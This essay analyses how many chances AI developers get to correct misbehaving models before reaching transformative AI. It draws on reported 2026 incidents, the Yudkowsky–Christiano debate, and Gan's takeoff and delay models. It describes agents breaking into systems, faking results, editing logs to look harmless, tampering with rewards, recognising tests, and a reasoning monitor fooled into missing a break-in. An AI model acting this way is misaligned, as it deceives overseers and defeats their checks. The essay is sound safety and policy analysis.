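Anthropic tested whether the Mythos 5 incident could recur by recreating it in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of the attempts. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, misbehaved in about 30%. If the simulation is a good guide, that is a real improvement, but the problem is not fully fixed.

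The problem extends beyond these companies' security tests. METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

These cases suggest that the cycle's length depends mostly on the kind of repair. Staff stopped the incidents within an hour to a few days of recognizing them. Anthropic took about seven weeks from the start of its review to publish an explanation of the models' behavior, and the studies of the AISI incident took about 12 weeks. Changing how models behave takes longer still. Anthropic's earliest known incident was in January, and its newer models still had a version of the problem in September. A six-month cycle therefore seems realistic, and perhaps optimistic, for repairs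 to a model's behavior.

### Failures that stay hidden

Anthropic took about seven months to discover the January break-in. The July search missed it, and Anthropic found it only while gathering records to share with METR. If the interval were nine months, a failure on the first day that stayed hidden for seven months would leave two months to understand and repair it.

These failures were also fairly easy to find. Anthropic saw no attempt to conceal evidence in the four incidents it investigated, and a broader search of about 481 million records found no other cases as serious. In the AISI incident, by contrast, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless after someone questioned it in public.

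Monitoring can miss a failure even when it has all the evidence. Anthropic tried a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the targets were simulated and nobody could be harmed. Systems that block actions as they happen did catch this behavior.

A repair can also appear to work when it hasn't. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of better training or because they detected that they were in a test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic's own simulation can't settle this, because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

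If models behave better after a correction only because they recognize tests, the developers have used up one chance to fix the problem and wrongly believe they succeeded. The race ending of *AI 2027* depends on a mistake of this kind.

### The first critical try

The count so far treats every correction as equally useful, whichever model it came from. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the danger of AI takeover, thinks this is wrong in the cases that matter most. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), he argues that people have to align AI, meaning make it reliably pursue the goals they intend, on the first critical try. This is the first time they run a system intelligent enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. He thinks people could eventually solve the problem with unlimited retries, but failing on this try would leave nobody alive to try again.

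Developers have to train and test an AI where its failures are survivable, then rely on the results in the critical try, where failure isn't survivable. Some problems may not appear until that try. For example, an AI that would overpower its developers if it could has no reason to reveal this while an attempt would fail. Yudkowsky also expects rapid gains in ability, which could break many safety methods at once.

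Paul Christiano replied the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepts that people must get the first critical try right, but argues that they can learn about alignment before it. He says researchers can build small models of the expected failures, study them, and compare methods, as in other sciences. Christiano thinks the lack of a second try makes the problem much harder for institutions, but not so much harder scientifically. No disaster has yet forced companies to solve alignment, so a company can go ahead without doing so.

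A simple calculation shows how much this disagreement matters. Suppose each completed correction has a 50% chance of making the final system safe. One correction then gives a 50% probability of success, three give 88%, and five give 97%. If there is also a 30% probability that nothing learned from controllable systems works on one that could take over, these figures fall to 35%, 61% and 68%, and no number of corrections can raise them above 70%. People who share Yudkowsky's view would put that probability much higher than 30%, and would expect a longer interval to help only if researchers used it to find methods they had good reason to trust in advance.

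The 2026 break-ins support Christiano's view of the science. Investigators traced part of the behavior to impossible tasks and faulty rewards. In the kind of safe experiment Christiano had in mind, Anthropic then trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating, and the model attacked simulated companies and tampered with its own rewards. OpenAI's decision to continue testing after the June alert also fits his concern about institutions, since the company had been warned but no disaster had yet forced it to stop.

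But none of these agents could have overpowered a government, so the incidents can't show that the repairs would work on an agent that could. Anthropic says its testing before release did not anticipate this behavior, even in models that people could still switch off. This weakly supports Yudkowsky, because the tests failed across a much smaller change than the one that worries him.

In *AI for AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a range of ability in which AI systems can contribute greatly to safety but can't yet disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. To make the safe period more productive, developers could use these systems to research alignment, test other models, strengthen computer security and check whether companies are keeping to agreements. The results could make it safe to build somewhat stronger systems, which could do better safety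 work in turn. This feedback loop would compete with the one that speeds up AI research.

Under Carlsmith's plan, people would still face a first critical try, but they could reach it after far more work than human researchers could have done alone. In the formula, AI labor would shorten the cycle. Carlsmith still thinks developers need to hold back. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, a later essay in the same series, he argues that each stage of development needs enough time to make the next one safe, even if AI systems do most or all of the alignment work.

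One difficulty is that the useful range may be narrow. An AI good enough to do excellent alignment research can probably also do excellent capability research, and a company in a race has a strong reason to use it for that. People also have to judge the results. If an AI hides flaws in its safety research, as Agent-4 appears to do in *AI 2027*, using more of it could make the next system more dangerous. Carlsmith's approach therefore works best while people can still check most of the work, but the AI is also least useful then.

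### Gan's model of an 18-month takeoff

No one can yet measure how much a month of safety work is worth, but researchers can model what a guess would imply. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the period from AC to TED-AI. The main inputs are judgments by the AI Futures Project. In the model, the period lasts 18 months at full speed, with a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI.

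Ability, F, rises from 0 at AC to 1 at TED-AI. At each moment there is a hazard, which is the monthly rate at which catastrophe occurs if it hasn't happened already:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

h(F) is the danger of having AI of that ability in use, and it adds up month by month. k(F) is the danger of moving to a stronger AI whose properties nobody knows yet, and it adds up with each gain in ability, however long the gain takes. S is the stock of safety knowledge. Knowledge gained early keeps reducing the hazard from all later systems.

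The hazard at any given ability and speed halves about every eight months if a company uses 5% of its computing power for safety, or every 2.9 months if it uses all of it. At the ordinary 5%, an 18-month takeoff therefore includes just over two halvings. To keep the final system's hazard near 1% a month, the company would need about 5.8 halvings, which would take nearly four years of safety research at 5%.

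Because AI speeds up research in the model, ability rises slowly at first and very fast at the end. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives the equations for this path, and they make it possible to compare the three six-month correction cycles that fit into 18 months:

| Months after AC | Share of the total gain in ability | Share of the total hazard |
| --- | --- | --- |
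| 0–6 | about 10% | about 3% |
| 6–12 | about 20% | about 8% |
| 12–18 | about 70% | about 89% |

The interval has time for three six-month correction cycles, but two of them end before most of the hazard begins. Three-quarters of the hazard falls in the last three months, when a new cycle can't finish before TED-AI arrives. A failure noticed at month 12 would occur in an AI less than a third of the way to TED-AI, and the repair would be ready only as TED-AI arrived.

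The path depends partly on Gan's assumptions, especially that research at TED-AI is ten times as fast as at AC with the same computing power. A smaller speedup would spread the gains more evenly.

### What slowing down can buy

A company that delays can use the time to learn. In one policy Gan considers, the company first puts all its computing power into safety research and then follows its original development path. If it starts that path a year late, its total computing power has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety research. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, even if safety research is only about 70% as productive as in the main calculation. Customers lose services worth 13% of their five-year value.

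A shared limit on the computing power companies can use to improve AI could help even more. In Gan's model of competition, three racing companies get from AC to TED-AI in 18 months, which leaves time for three six-month cycles. A shared limit that maximizes their combined gains would extend this to 69 months, enough for 11 cycles, and lower the chance of catastrophe to about 4%.

Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would lower the risk from 75% to 40%, a figure that the AI Futures Project had suggested. Because the model assumes that a year's delay helps, its results are not evidence that delay works. The model does describe when that benefit disappears.

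The simplest way for delay to add risk is for safety research to produce nothing useful. Slowing down then adds months of exposure to dangerous systems without adding protection. Delay can also add risk if nearly all the danger comes from having AI in use and hardly any from moving to stronger systems. Gan's central case assumes that, at full speed, half the danger comes from each.

The model also assumes that safety knowledge carries over to stronger AI, which Yudkowsky disputes. If the knowledge loses value as AI improves, a company needs more productive safety research to get the same protection. The model counts no hazard after TED-AI because it assumes that a controlled TED-AI can help align its successors. If the critical try comes later, a delay before TED-AI may not reduce the worst danger.

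Competition is another reason for failure. If one company slows down alone, its rivals slow only partly in response, and risk falls much less than it would under a common rule. Putting more resources into safety without slowing down also has a limited effect. If every racing company gave safety a quarter of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to about 54%. In September 2026 six leading AI and chip companies signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits, but it sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model it doesn't slow the race.

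Between countries, the danger is that a rival catches up. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers a rival that is six months behind and gets about 81% of its initial progress by learning from the leader. If the leader stopped completely, the rival would need 12 months to catch up, because there is less to copy as the gap closes. If both countries pause, each can still cheat, and growing computing power makes cheating faster. After two years of the pause, the rival would need less than six months to reach the leader's level, down from 12 at the start.

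This shortens the time the other side has to discover the cheating and respond. In Gan's example, voluntary cooperation remains worthwhile for almost 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to nearly 32 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. A pause of several years, such as the one in *AI 2040*, would need cheap, fast inspection or some other change that keeps cooperation worthwhile for longer.

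Theft could remove the lead in a day. Christiano has pointed out that it can make slowing down risky, since a company that pauses still has a very capable model in its data center that others want. A thief could continue development from that model, with less concern for safety, while its owner paused. A developer that expects to need a pause therefore has to secure its models well before the pause begins. The break-ins give some reason for concern, because OpenAI's agents reached 956 stored secrets inside the company, although it saw no effect on customers' data.

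### Amodei's proposed wait

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in September that companies should slow AI development without stopping it, so that work on preventing risks can keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). In November he proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can be used to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version and is delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

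The wait is meant to counter the feedback loop that shortens the interval. Anthropic's rule covers only research meant to make future models more capable, so staff could use the new model for safety work during the wait. For that short time, this is close to what Carlsmith recommends, except that the company can continue capability research with the previous model.

How many chances the wait adds depends on how many models it applies to. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days inadequate and supposes, for the sake of argument, that AI's rapid self-improvement takes six more generations of Claude. The table adds six waits to a nine-month interval, on the generous assumption that each one delays everything by its full length:

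| Wait per model | Total wait | New interval | Chances with a 6-month cycle | Chances with a 12-month cycle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 9 months | 1 | 0 |
| 14 days | nearly 3 months | nearly 12 months | 1 | 0 |
| 60 days | nearly 12 months | about 21 months | 3 | 1 |
| 90 days | nearly 18 months | about 27 months | 4 | 2 |

Anthropic's 14-day wait would add no chances to correct mistakes here, while the proposed law could add two or three if the shorter cycle applies. The actual gain would be smaller because research continues during each wait. It would be smaller still if fewer models come between the first dangerous capability and the full catastrophic combination.

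By Gan's figures, if a company halted all capability research once, just after AC, and continued ordinary safety work, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 74% with a 14-day halt, 69% with a 60-day halt and 66% with a 90-day halt. The AI Futures Project has considered a rule more like Amodei's, but its example keeps new models out of AI research for nine months. Gan finds that such a lag can lower the leading country's own risk but raise the world's if a rival keeps racing, because it slows the leader most near the end, when the rival has very capable AI and can catch up.

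A wait could also help if it gave developers time to find a failure before the new model shaped its successor. OpenAI's agents were active for 68 days between their first note and the alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests. A 90-day wait would have covered that period, a 60-day wait would have ended about a week too soon, and a 14-day wait would have ended before any agent reached the internet. Even the 90-day wait would have helped only if it included the right tests. Anthropic's January incident would have lasted longer than any of these waits.

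Lifland thinks even the longer version is far too short. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices developers and societies make. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) agrees that slowing down would help but believes it would take many years to make the risk very small. He wants an immediate pause in AI research, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears authoritarian states would build advanced AI first.

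The AI Futures Project puts the leading country's advantage over its nearest rival at four to eight months. One wait of 60 to 90 days fits within that lead. Six such waits would take 12 to 18 months if each delayed progress by its full length, so a rival that didn't also wait could overtake the leader.
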